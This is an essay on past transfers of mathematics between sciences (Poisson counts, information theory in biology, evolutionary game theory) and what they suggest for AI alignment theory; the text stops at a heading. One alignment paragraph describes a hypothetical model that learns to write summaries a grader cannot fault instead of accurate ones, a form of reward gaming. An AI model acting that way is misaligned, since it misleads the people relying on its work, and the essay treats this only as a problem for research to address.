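# What past transfers of formal frameworks between sciences predict for AI alignment theory

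## What moves when one science borrows another's mathematics

Sciences often borrow mathematics from one another. Biologists use a pair of equations, the Lotka–Volterra model, to describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall together. Herfeld notes in *Model Transfer in Science* that researchers have also used these equations to study the growth of cancer cells in medicine and the business cycle in economics. Biologists have borrowed information theory and game theory, and neural network researchers have borrowed statistical physics. One of the newest borrowers is AI alignment theory, which tries to explain in general terms when an AI system will pursue what its developers or users intend, and why it might not. Its researchers are importing mathematics from economics, statistics, physics and evolutionary biology. Some older imports produced results that the borrowing science still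 uses, and others faded. To judge the new imports by the old ones, we must first describe both in the same terms.

A formal framework is a connected set of mathematical definitions, equations and results that describes some class of systems. In a transfer, one science (the receiving field) uses a framework that another (the source field) developed. The Poisson distribution, one of the standard examples Herfeld lists, is small enough to show all the parts.

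### One formula in three places

The distribution bears the name of the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, who published it in 1837 in a book on the probability of wrongful convictions. It gives the chance of counting exactly k events in some stretch of time or space when the average count is λ:

P(k) = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!

The Poisson distribution follows from dividing an interval into n thin slices, each of which contains an event with probability λ/n, independently of the others. The chance of no event is then (1 − λ/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λ) as n grows, and the probabilities of other counts follow in the same way. The variance of the count (its average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean.

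The derivation works only if one event does not change the chance of another, the average rate stays constant, and two events never fall in the same slice. These conditions, which the framework's equations depend on, are its construction assumptions. They must hold in the field that borrows the framework or be replaced by others that do.

In 1898 the statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz applied the formula to deaths from horse kicks in 14 corps of the Prussian army between 1875 and 1894. Statisticians of the time trusted their methods only on large datasets, and according to Unwin and Venables in *Deaths by Horse-kick and other Hazards in the Prussian Army*, Bortkiewicz wanted to show that they could also analyze small counts. The corps recorded 196 deaths over 280 corps-years, so λ, the mean number of deaths per corps per year, is 0.7.

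| Deaths in a corps in one year | Corps-years observed | Corps-years from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144 | 139 |
| 1 | 91 | 97 |
| 2 | 32 | 34 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |

The variance of the observed counts is about 0.76, close to the mean. The astronomer Simon Newcomb applied the distribution before Bortkiewicz did, using it in 1860 to calculate how often stars scattered evenly over the sky would lie close together. Sheynin (2008) notes this earlier use in *Bortkiewicz' Alleged Discovery* but credits Bortkiewicz with making the distribution generally known.

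A mapping assigns each symbol of a transferred framework a meaning in the receiving field. Here the mapping is almost trivial, because k is the number of dead soldiers in one corps in one year, which anyone with the army's records can count. The construction assumptions hold less well, since the corps differed in size and larger ones presumably had more kicks, but these differences were evidently too small to spoil the fit.

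The same formula proved more useful to telephone engineers. Agner Krarup Erlang, who worked for the Copenhagen Telephone Company, showed in 1909 that if callers ring at random, the number of calls in any interval follows Poisson's law. The gaps between calls then follow the exponential distribution, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Erlang, Agner Krarup* explains. In 1917 Erlang built on this to derive a formula for lost calls and waiting times, which telephone companies in many countries soon adopted, according to MacTutor's *Agner Krarup Erlang*. Kingman dates queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to the 1909 paper. Erlang's work is a lasting result, meaning one that specialists in the receiving field did not have before the transfer and still use decades later.

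Network engineers later assumed that data on the internet arrives the way phone calls do. Paxson and Floyd (1995), in *Wide Area Traffic*, checked this against 24 recordings of traffic. Within any one hour, the times at which people started remote logins or file-transfer sessions fit Poisson's law. Each start usually involves a new person, so the starts are nearly independent. The individual packets within a login session did not fit, because they come in bursts as somebody types and then stops to think. An exponential curve with the correct average gap put nearly 70% of packets more than a second apart, but only about 15% were. Engineers knew what the model's symbols stood for and could measure them, but the assumption of independence failed, and simulations that relied on it could badly underestimate delays.

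The third use is to test two competing explanations. When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, a few survive and their descendants are resistant. Biologists disagreed about whether contact with the virus produced the resistance or whether some bacteria had already mutated before the virus arrived. *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943) showed that the two accounts imply different variances. If contact produces resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, so the number of survivors in a culture follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If mutations come earlier, the number of mutations is still Poisson, but the number of resistant bacteria is not, because mutants breed. A mutation that happens τ units of time before the count leaves about e^τ descendants, so a culture with one early mutation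 holds a very large number of resistant cells. This growth multiplies the mean count from that moment's mutations by e^τ and the variance by e^(2τ), which makes the variance larger than the mean.

Ten samples from a single culture gave a mean of 16.7 resistant colonies and a variance of 15, which showed that the counting method added no extra scatter. Samples from twelve cultures grown in parallel gave a mean of 30 and a variance of 6,620. The much larger variance between cultures ruled out the hypothesis that contact with the virus caused the resistance, for this virus and this strain.

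Luria and Delbrück then used the formula to measure something nobody could see. In another experiment 29 of 87 cultures had no resistant bacteria at all. Setting e^(−λ) equal to 29/87 gives an average of 1.1 mutations per culture, and with 240 million bacteria in each, that comes to about three mutations per billion bacteria per division. The mapping has two steps here. The symbol λ stands for a concept, the mean number of mutations, and the share of cultures without survivors ties that concept to something on a laboratory bench. (Herfeld reports a similar distinction, between "conceptual" and "concrete" mapping, from work on game theory in cancer research.)

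Biologists still use the method. *Complementary killing activities of Pbunavirus LS1 and Bruynoghevirus LUZ24 phages*, a 2025 paper on viruses that infect a different bacterium, estimated mutation frequency from the share of 90 small cultures in which every cell died. But the mathematics has changed. Later researchers kept Poisson's law for the mutations and derived a new distribution for the mutants, first for the simple case and then for mutants that grow faster or slower than normal cells (*Fluctuation Analysis*). In *The Luria-Delbrück Fluctuation Test*, Greenspan and Kukan (2024) consider the revised method valuable today.

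### Comparisons without equations

Many borrowings between sciences carry no mathematics. *Models in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises the philosopher Mary Hesse's distinction between material analogies, which rest on shared or similar features, and formal ones, in which the same equations describe both things. A father's relation to his children may resemble a state's relation to its citizens, but nobody can calculate anything about the state from it. A pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit, however, obey the same equation when the pendulum's swings are small, so replacing length over gravity with inductance times capacitance turns the formula for the pendulum's period, 2π√(ℓ/g), into the formula for the circuit's, 2π√(LC).

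Loose comparisons can lead researchers to good questions. But a field can borrow a word such as "entropy" or "fitness" without its equation, and from the outside this looks much the same as borrowing both.

### Five questions for any transfer

1. What did the receiving field carry over? It may be a single formula, a body of theorems, a way of calculating, or only vocabulary.
2. What does each symbol stand for in the receiving field, and can anyone measure it?
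3. Which construction assumptions had to hold? A good fit does not settle this, because different assumptions can lead to the same curve. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, in Herfeld's account, holds that a transfer is justified only when someone has checked the assumptions themselves in the new setting.
4. What did the framework imply that could have proved false? Some equations are identities, true by definition, so that no observation could contradict them. That 280 corps-years times an average of 0.7 deaths makes 196 deaths is an identity, and it holds whatever the horses do. That the variance should be close to the mean is a real prediction.
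5. What did the receiving field alter on arrival?

### The alignment problem

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The adjustable numbers in those steps are called weights. A large model has billions of them, and engineers don't set them by hand.

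Training finds them. The developers choose a loss, a formula that scores how far the network's output on an example falls from the desired one. A computer works out, for every weight w, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss L, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Then it takes the next batch of examples and does the same again, a great many times.

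Language models usually also go through reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer or carries out a task, the attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score may come from a person, another model that imitates people's judgements, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

None of this determines what the network does outside training. For example, if a curve f(x) passes exactly through the training points at x₁, …, xₙ, so does f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ) for any number c. All these functions have zero training loss, but they can differ by any amount between and beyond the points. Real training favours some solutions over others, but nobody can tell from the training loss alone which one it has found.

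Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty. Suppose a human grader rewards models for good summaries of documents. One model might learn to write accurate summaries, while another might learn to write summaries that the grader will find no fault with. If the grader catches every error, both earn the same reward. If the grader misses some, the second model earns at least as much as the first, and the two behave differently in the cases where the difference is hardest to notice.

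In *Learning Theory*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which funds research on these problems, lists several ways a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely, including inputs unlike those in training, an adversary who supplies the worst possible prompt, a reward that does not capture what the developers wanted, and human oversight that fails. Developers can test for such failures, but only on the cases they think to try. A theory that covers untried cases is therefore appealing, as are the sciences that already have theories of incentives, learning and selection.

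### What alignment theory borrows

Economics and game theory offer models of incentives and equilibrium, a state in which no party gains by changing its own behaviour alone. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* proposes using these models to steer AI agents that act strategically. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, offers proofs about when a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system. Statistical learning theory bounds a model's average error on new examples from the same source as the training examples. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that draws on algebraic geometry, relates the shape of the set of low-loss weights to the solutions that training reaches. Statistical physics supplies the concepts of free energy and phase transitions, which researchers use to describe sudden changes in a network during training.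 Evolutionary biology supplies equations for how selection spreads a trait through a population, with reward replacing reproductive success.

Some of this borrowing is deliberate policy. Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, announced a meeting alongside a £15 million fund. A core aim was to bring more experts in complexity theory and learning dynamics into safety work, including people new to the subject. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* cites the concept of entropy, which made information theory tractable, as a precedent, and suggests that formalising some intuitive idea in AI security might do the same.

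Several kinds of evidence bear on whether such hopes are reasonable, and each has limits. Case histories show how a transfer went step by step, but Herfeld observes that philosophers have mostly studied successes. Publication counts cover failures too, though they measure attention, and researchers can discuss an idea for years without learning anything from it. Philosophical analysis can clarify what would justify a transfer, but not how often transfers meet that standard. A theorem is certain given its assumptions, but it leaves open whether any real network satisfies them. Measurements on trained models can show whether the assumptions hold, but only for the models measured.

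## Case history: information theory in biology

Biologists took up information theory twice. The first attempt, in the 1950s, drew wide publicity but left few results. The second accelerated in the 1990s and has produced measurements that specialists still build on. Both attempts used the same mathematics, so comparing them helps show what else a transfer needs.

### What Shannon defined

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wanted to know how much a telegraph or telephone line can carry. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he treated a message as one choice from a set of possible messages and set its meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. The amount of information depends only on how many alternatives there were and how likely each was. A choice between two equally likely alternatives carries one bit, and a teletype symbol, which is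 one of 32, carries five.

For alternatives with unequal probabilities p(x), the average per choice is the entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 89% of the time has only half a bit, because the result is easier to predict.

Now suppose that somebody sends X down a noisy line and Y arrives. The mutual information is the total variety of what arrives, less the part that noise alone produces:

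I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The capacity of the line is the largest value this can take when the sender can choose how often to use each symbol.

Suppose a line transmits 0s and 1s and flips 11% of them at random. If the sender uses both equally often, both also arrive equally often, so the entropy of the output, H(Y), is one bit. Once we know which symbol was sent, the remaining uncertainty about the output is −0.89 log₂ 0.89 − 0.11 log₂ 0.11, or 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50 bits. The line therefore carries 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 bits per symbol. No other mix of 0s and 1s does better, since H(Y) cannot exceed one bit and the uncertainty from noise is the same for every mix.

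The capacity is only half, even though the line gets 89% of symbols right, because the receiver does not know which ones are wrong. Sending every symbol three times and taking the majority cuts the error rate to 3.4%, at a third of the speed. Further repetition removes more errors but slows the line towards a standstill. Shannon proved that a sender can avoid this slowdown by encoding long blocks of symbols together. Errors can then be made as rare as desired at any rate below capacity. Above capacity, no method can do this.

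The proof assumes that the possible messages are known, that the probabilities stay fixed, and that sender and receiver share a code. Telephone engineers could measure or arrange all of this.

### Counting the bits in a bacterium

In 1952 Henry Quastler, a physician turned radiation researcher, organised a symposium on information theory in biology at the University of Illinois. According to the website Information Philosopher, its contributors made the first estimates of the information in a crystal, a protein, a bacterial cell and a human being. Quastler's own essay related information to fourteen activities, from "arranging" to "systematizing". A review for the American Institute of Physics called the essays practical and pointed to one by H. R. Branson that calculated the information content of 26 proteins.

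A few years later Morowitz calculated that a typical bacterial cell contains 4.6 × 10¹⁰ bits. The DNA of the common gut bacterium *E. coli*, about 4.6 million base pairs at two bits each, contains roughly 9 million bits, about one five-thousandth as much. The numbers differ because they count different things, and neither is a mistake. Shannon's measure requires a list of the alternatives and a probability for each. A telegraph company has such a list, but nobody had one for all the states a cell could be in, so anyone doing the calculation had to choose one, and that choice largely determined the answer.

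It is also unclear what would have followed if the total had been ten times larger. Morowitz did compare the figure with the heat that growing bacteria give off, but most of this work made no such comparison with measurements. The symposium volume's introduction, reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Information Theory in Biology*, described quantification as a first stage and acknowledged that only a few of the papers had tried to go beyond it.

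### Twenty out of sixty-four

Other theorists of the 1950s had the more precise problem of explaining why 64 triplets of DNA bases should stand for only 20 amino acids. DNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, the bases A, C, G and T. (In RNA, the related molecule that cells use as a template for proteins, U takes the place of T.) A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. Pairs of bases give only 16 combinations, so an amino acid seemed to need at least three bases, which give 64.

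The physicist George Gamow suggested in 1954 that the order of the bases within a triplet makes no difference, which leaves exactly 20 combinations. But in his scheme neighbouring triplets overlapped, which would have prevented some amino acids from ever being adjacent. Sydney Brenner showed that real proteins do not obey this restriction.

Gamow also founded the RNA Tie Club, whose twenty members each received a tie with an amino acid embroidered on it. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Defining the Genetic Coding Problem, 1954-1957*, the club never met, but its members circulated drafts. One of these was *Comma-less Codes*, by Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956). Nothing in the chain marks where one triplet stops and the next begins, so a reader who starts one base late gets a different message. Crick and colleagues supposed that only some triplets mean anything, and that evolution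 had picked them so that every misaligned triplet is nonsense. Golomb (1962), in *Genetic Coding*, explained the idea with English words. A dictionary that contains BAT and END cannot also contain ATE or TEN, because both appear inside BATEND.

The size of the largest such dictionary takes three steps to work out.

1. AAA cannot be a word, since in AAAAAA it appears at every starting point. The same goes for CCC, GGG and UUU, so 60 triplets remain.
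2. These 60 fall into groups of three that are rotations of one another, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. If ACG is a word, then ACGACG is a possible message, and it contains both of the others. Each group can therefore supply one word at most.
3. That gives (64 − 4) / 3 = 20.

Crick and colleagues also wrote out a dictionary with 20 entries. Their argument had produced the number of amino acids without assuming it. They remained cautious, and ended by remarking that the idea might conceivably matter to biology, but "in any case it makes a nice problem."

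On 27 May 1961 Heinrich Matthaei, who worked with Marshall Nirenberg at the US National Institutes of Health, added artificial RNA made only of U to 20 test tubes of bacterial extract, each containing a different radioactive amino acid. The tube with phenylalanine produced radioactive protein, which showed that UUU coded for phenylalanine (Sharrer, *Nirenberg's Genetic Code Chart, 1961-66*). In a comma-free code, UUU cannot code for any amino acid. Similar experiments showed that RNA made only of C yields chains of proline and RNA made only of A yields chains of lysine (*Understanding biochemistry*), so three of the first four triplets that the theory had ruled out did code for amino acids.

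Cells keep the triplets aligned by reading a gene from a fixed starting point, three bases at a time. Crick helped show this with a virus in which one or two extra bases made a gene useless, while three extra bases, suitably placed, left it partly working. The 1956 note had mentioned the possibility of counting in threes from a fixed point but did not pursue it, for lack of evidence either way. In his Nobel lecture of December 1962, reprinted with annotations in Science in the Classroom's *Can Crick crack the code?*, Crick listed comma-free codes among the proposals to reject.

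The exact match was misleading because very different rules could produce it. Golomb, who had worked on the mathematics of these codes, complained that almost any arbitrary rule will turn 64 into 20. Gamow's and Crick's rules both do so, though they have nothing in common. The theorists had also misjudged what evolution would favour. Golomb later summed up the period's method as asking, "How would Nature have done it, if she were as clever as I?" Many assumed that the code would pack information as densely as possible, but *Ode to the Code* (Hayes, 2004) reports that density matters little to most organisms and that tolerance of errors looks far more important. In one computer experiment it describes, only one of a million random codes limited the damage from errors better than the real one.

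The comma-free code did have one merit that the bit counts lacked. It forbade particular triplets, so a single experiment could sink it.

### "The Bandwagon"

By then Shannon had objected to how other fields were using the theory. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' professional group on information theory, asked in its newsletter whether members should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon replied in 1956 with a 573-word editorial called "The Bandwagon". In it he warned that the theory's popularity had outrun its accomplishments and could collapse once people noticed that a few exciting words do not solve their problems. Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman tell the story in *TMI*, a chapter of their Shannon biography.

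In the editorial, Shannon called some results in other fields promising and predicted that many of information theory's concepts would prove useful there. But he described the core of the subject as a branch of mathematics, a deductive system, and held that applying it elsewhere requires "the slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification" rather than just translating words.

Psychologists were also taking up information theory in the 1950s, and they did run experiments. In 1952 W. E. Hick found that the time people need to react to one of several lights grows with the logarithm of the number of lights, as if they took in bits at a steady rate. George Miller reported in 1956 that listeners can sort tones into only about six pitches without mistakes, a capacity of roughly 2.5 bits. But Miller also found that people can repeat back about nine binary digits or about five short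 English words. Nine binary digits carry 9 bits, while five words drawn from a list of a thousand carry about 50. Short-term memory is evidently limited by the number of items, not the number of bits. Hick's law is still in use, but most psychologists turned to studying how people group and store what they remember, and a measure that ignores meaning was little help with that.

### Measuring instead of estimating

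The revival owed a good deal to research on the fly's H1 neuron, which responds to sideways motion across the field of view and helps control flight. Like most neurons, H1 signals in spikes, electrical pulses that are all alike, so only their timing can carry information. In 1952 Donald MacKay and Warren McCulloch pointed out that precisely timed spikes could carry a great deal of it. Researchers disputed for decades whether real neurons use this capacity, since small differences in timing might be noise that the brain averages away.

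Strong, Koberle and colleagues (1998), in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, measured both terms of the mutual information directly. They fixed a fly in front of a screen showing stripes that moved randomly from side to side, and divided the recording of its neural spikes into three-millisecond slots, so that each stretch became a "word" of spikes and gaps. The frequencies of the words over a long, varied recording gave a total entropy of 157 bits per second. Then they showed the same movement repeatedly. The words still differed a little between showings, and this variation gave the noise entropy. Subtracting the noise entropy from the total leaves 78 bits per second, or 1.8 bits per spike, of information about the movement.

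About half of the entropy in the spikes reflected what the fly saw. As Strong and colleagues narrowed the time bins from 800 milliseconds to two, the entropy rose about fortyfold and the information rose roughly in proportion. If fine timing were only noise, the information would have levelled off.

Estimating the probabilities was the difficult part, because a stretch of 100 milliseconds has some 200,000 likely words, and seeing each of them even once would take hours of recording. Too little data makes the entropy estimate too low. Strong and colleagues therefore computed the entropy for shorter words and for growing portions of the data, extrapolated to an unlimited recording, and checked the result against a lower bound based on how often the same word occurred twice. Nemenman, Lewen and colleagues (2008), in *Neural Coding of Natural Stimuli*, returned to the fly's motion-sensitive neurons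 with more natural stimuli and found information in timing finer than a millisecond.

The method then spread to the chemistry inside cells. Cheong, Rhee and colleagues (2011), in *Information Transduction Capacity of Noisy Biochemical Signaling Networks*, studied TNF, a molecule that triggers inflammation. They exposed mouse cells to various doses and, 30 minutes later, measured how much of the protein NF-κB had entered the nucleus in each of several thousand cells. Genetically identical cells respond differently to the same dose, and the spread of their responses is the noise. Capacity is calculated for the most favourable mix of doses, so it doesn't depend on how often cells in a living mouse meet each dose, which nobody knew.

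The capacity was 0.92 bits. A yes-or-no signal that is wrong 1% of the time has the same capacity, so at that moment a cell can tell little more than whether TNF is present. Cheong and colleagues then tested whether a second protein in the same cell, ATF-2, adds information. Alone it carries 0.85 bits. For bell-shaped noise, a channel carries ½ log₂(1 + s) bits, where s is the ratio of signal to noise, and these ratios add when two channels have independent noise. The two proteins would therefore carry 1.27 bits together if their noise were independent, but the measured figure was 1.05. A model in which both share a noisy first step predicted 1.03, which places the bottleneck at the cell's TNF receptors. Groups of 14 cells together carried up to 1.8 bits.

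These figures come from measuring each cell at a single time point. Researchers who later tracked NF-κB in individual cells over time found that the full course of the response carries more information about the dose than an on/off switch could.

### Where a cell is in an embryo

In a fruit-fly embryo a few hours old, each cell must develop according to its position between head and tail. Four "gap genes" help provide information about that position, because the amounts of protein they produce vary along the body. Biologists traditionally described each gene as switched on in some regions and off in others, in which case each could provide at most one bit.

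Dubuis, Tkačik and colleagues (2012), in *Positional information, in bits*, stained the gap-gene proteins in 24 embryos and measured how brightly each position glowed. Single genes carried between 1.75 and 2.26 bits, so intermediate levels vary little enough from embryo to embryo to be informative, and the on/off picture misses almost half of what is there. For one gene, the error in position is

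σₓ = σ_g / |dḡ/dx|

which is the scatter in the protein level divided by the steepness of its average profile. With all four genes, Dubuis and colleagues found an error of about 1% of the embryo's length almost everywhere. The stripes that other genes form slightly later are accurate to about 1% as well.

An error of that size over the measured middle 80% of the embryo corresponds to log₂(0.8 / (0.01 × 4.13)), or about 4.3 bits. (The factor 4.13 comes from the entropy of a bell curve.) *Scale invariance in early embryonic development* gives a similar figure, 4.2 bits, for the four genes together. But specifying a separate identity for each of the roughly 58 cells in that stretch would take log₂ 58, or 5.9 bits. *Finding the last bits of positional information* (2023) counted 74 cells along the axis and put the shortfall at 1.39 bits, about 22%. Occasionally an error is large enough that a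 cell's protein levels fit a neighbour's position better than its own. If the errors of nearby cells are correlated over about 15% of the embryo's length, the correlations hold enough information to make up the shortfall. *Neighborhood-informed positional information for precise cell identity specification* (May 2026) extends the framework from single cells to their surroundings.

None of this proves that cells use the information, because an experimenter can read a position from protein levels that the embryo ignores. Petkova and colleagues used mutants to test whether cells do use it. From normal embryos, they calculated which position each combination of gap-gene levels indicates. They then measured the levels in mutants with altered gap genes, converted them into positions by the same rule, and correctly predicted where the later stripes would form, with no adjustable parameters. *Searching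 for physical principles of morphogenesis*, a review from November 2025, singles out this work as a model case.

### The five questions, asked of both periods

| Question | 1950s | Since the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| What did biologists carry over? | The entropy formula, ideas about codes, and a large vocabulary | Entropy, mutual information and capacity, as quantities to measure |
| What did the symbols stand for? | States of a cell that nobody could list; triplets that nobody could yet read | Spike patterns, doses, protein levels and positions, all recorded |
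| Which assumptions had to hold? | That the chosen alternatives and their probabilities were the right ones | That conditions stayed steady across repeats and the samples were large enough |
| What could have proved false? | Very little in the bit counts; the ban on certain triplets in the comma-free code | That fine spike timing is noise; that two pathways are independent; where stripes form in mutants |
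| What did biologists alter? | Almost nothing | They added corrections for limited data and mostly left out the coding theorem |

The main change was that biologists could now measure the probabilities. Anyone at Quastler's symposium could have written down the formula for mutual information, but to calculate it they would have needed the distribution of responses to one fixed signal. Measuring that distribution takes hours of recordings from one neuron, or thousands of cells stained and measured individually.

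The later researchers learned something because they used the measured values to decide between accounts that biologists already disagreed about, or to predict the result of an experiment. Measurement alone would not have been enough, because the equation of information with total entropy minus noise entropy is a mathematical identity, which no measurement on a fly could disprove.

They also took over less of Shannon's theory than their vocabulary suggests. Under the coding theorem, a sender who can encode long blocks can send messages with almost no errors, but a cell exposed to TNF may have to respond to a single dose. A capacity of 0.92 bits therefore summarizes how much the responses to different doses overlap, and does not guarantee that any cell responds correctly.

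## Case history: game theory in evolutionary biology

Biologists also took up game theory twice, and again the first attempt had little lasting influence. The biologists who succeeded on the second attempt defined the players differently. Better measurement does not explain their success this time, since the two attempts came only a few years apart.

### Games and payoffs

Game theory deals with decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set it out in a book in 1944. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy can be pure, such as always attacking, or mixed, such as attacking half the time at random. In the original theory, the payoffs are utilities, numbers that express how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another,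 and the players choose by reasoning. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by switching alone.

### A species against nature

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the first detailed attempt to apply game theory to evolution, in *Evolution and the theory of games* (1961). He treated a whole population as the player and the environment as its opponent, and defined utility as the population's chance of surviving one more generation. He expected natural populations to follow the "maximin" strategy, the one whose worst outcome is the least bad.

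Suppose a population of one type of plant has a 90% chance of surviving a wet year and a 30% chance of surviving a dry one, while a population of another type has chances of 40% and 80%. If a mixed population's chance is the average over its members, a population in which 40% of the plants are the first type has a 60% chance in either kind of year. Every other mix has a lower chance in one kind of year, so this mix is the maximin strategy.

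But weather is not an opponent choosing the worst outcome, so there is no particular reason to prepare for the worst case. Selection also works mainly within populations, so a type that leaves more offspring than its neighbours will spread even if it makes the whole population more likely to die out. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023) concludes that Lewontin's analogy was striking but started no research programme. *Models as products of interdisciplinary exchange* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) reports, from Lewontin himself, that he soon gave up on it, partly because the model did not fit the way genes separate and recombine.

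### Sons and daughters

In 1930, R. A. Fisher explained why most species produce equal numbers of sons and daughters. When males are scarce, the average son has more offspring than the average daughter. Mothers inclined to have sons therefore have more grandchildren, and males become more common until the advantage is gone. W. D. Hamilton, a geneticist at Imperial College London, later treated each mother as a player in a game.

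This assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. Hamilton (1967) considered insects, including many parasitic wasps, in which a few females lay their eggs in one host, the offspring mate there, and only the mated daughters leave. A mother's sons then compete largely with each other.

Let n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in a host. One mother makes a fraction x of her eggs sons, and the others make a fraction c. Her contribution to the next generation is her own daughters plus the matings her sons win:

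W = (1 − x) + x(n − M)/M, where M = x + (n − 1)c

Here M is the number of males on the host and n − M the number of females, counting one mother's clutch as 1. If c is the best strategy against itself, the slope of W must be zero at x = c. That slope is −2 + 1/c − 1/(nc), so

c = (n − 1)/2n

Hamilton called this ratio "unbeatable". The table compares it with typical figures for the wasps that pollinate figs, taken from *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps*.

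| Mothers | Sons, by the formula | Sons, in fig wasps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 40% |
| 10 | 45% | |
| Very many | 50% | about 50% |

The zero for a lone mother means that she should produce only enough sons to fertilise all her daughters. Fig wasps need some extra males because the males also chew the exit hole.

The unbeatable ratio produces more sons than is best for the group. Two mothers on the same host would send out the most daughters if they had hardly any sons. But if one of them switched to a quarter sons, her sons would father nearly all the offspring on that host. By Hamilton's figures, her payoff would rise from 2 to 2.5 and the other mother's would fall to 1. A population of mothers with hardly any sons could therefore be invaded, which Lewontin's approach could not have shown.

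Hamilton listed more than 20 kinds of insects and mites in which siblings usually mate and males are scarce. In one wasp species, 59 of 108 broods contained exactly one male. In H. G. Wylie's experiments on another wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*, undisturbed females had 20% sons, while females who found other females present and the host already parasitised had 59%. Hamilton counted this as support only for the direction of the effect, because the simple model for such cases never predicts more than 25% sons.

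Fig wasps are convenient for testing the formula because the mothers die inside the fig, where researchers can count them. But Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, found a simpler reason for the trend. They let females of five species lay eggs for one hour, then killed the females with ether. Between 66% and 70% of the offspring were male, compared with 14% to 21% for females who laid eggs all their lives. The mothers lay sons first, so a female who lays fewer eggs because the fig is crowded will have a larger share of sons even if she doesn't respond to her rivals in any other way.

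This is consistent with the formula, which gives the sex ratio that selection should favour, not how wasps achieve it. Selection may have produced laying sons first as a rule of thumb. But if the laying order could have arisen for another reason, the close match in the table is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Hawks and doves

Many animals fight without doing much harm. Male deer, for example, lock antlers and push when they could stab. Biologists usually explained this restraint by saying that killing would be bad for the species. In the late 1960s George Price wrote a long paper that explained it by the benefit to individuals. John Maynard Smith refereed the paper for *Nature* and recommended cuts, and Price put it aside. In 1973 the two published a joint paper built on the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. If almost the whole population plays an ESS, no rare alternative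 can spread.

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, gave the formal definition. Write E(J, I) for the payoff to an animal playing J against one playing I. Then I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I)

or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

A rare mutant playing J meets almost only I-players, so the first condition usually determines whether J can spread. If J does exactly as well as I against I-players, the result depends on the rare meetings with J-players, in which I must do better than J.

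In biology, the symbols of game theory took on new meanings. A payoff became a change in fitness, the number of offspring an animal can expect to leave. Maynard Smith thought this removed a difficulty in applying game theory to people, which is how to measure money and the risk of death on one scale. For an animal, food and injury share a scale because both affect reproduction. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) wrote that in this theory "natural selection replaces reason," because players inherit their strategies rather than choose them, and those with better strategies leave more offspring.

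The best-known example is the hawk-dove game, which goes back to *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976). Two animals of the same species want something worth 2 units of fitness. A "hawk" fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury reduces its fitness by 4. A "dove" displays but retreats if attacked. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning 2 or losing 4, an average of −1. Two doves each win half the time, an average of 1.

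| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction p of the population are hawks and animals meet at random, a hawk's average payoff is −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p and a dove's is 1 − p. These are equal when p = 1/2. Hawks do better and spread when p is below 1/2, and doves do when p is above it. In general, the stable share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury, as long as the loss is larger.

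The mixed strategy of playing hawk half the time is also an ESS. Every strategy averages 1/2 against it, so its stability depends on the second condition. Against a mutant that plays hawk with probability q, the half-and-half strategy earns 2(q − 1/2)² more than the mutant earns against another copy of itself. This difference is positive unless q is 1/2.

Everyone averages 1/2 in the stable population. In a population of doves everyone would average 1, but a single hawk there would earn 2.

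### From stability to change

The ESS condition identifies a resting point but does not describe how a population gets there. In 1978 Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker added an equation for that, which later authors named the replicator equation. If the number of animals playing strategy i grows at a rate equal to its average payoff fᵢ, the strategy's share xᵢ of the population changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

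where f̄ is the average payoff in the whole population. A strategy's share grows when it does better than average. For the hawks above this becomes dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive below one half and negative above it, so any population that starts with both types approaches an even mix.

The equation relies on the assumptions that the population is large, animals meet at random, offspring play the same strategy as their parents, and payoffs translate directly into growth.

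### Contests in the field

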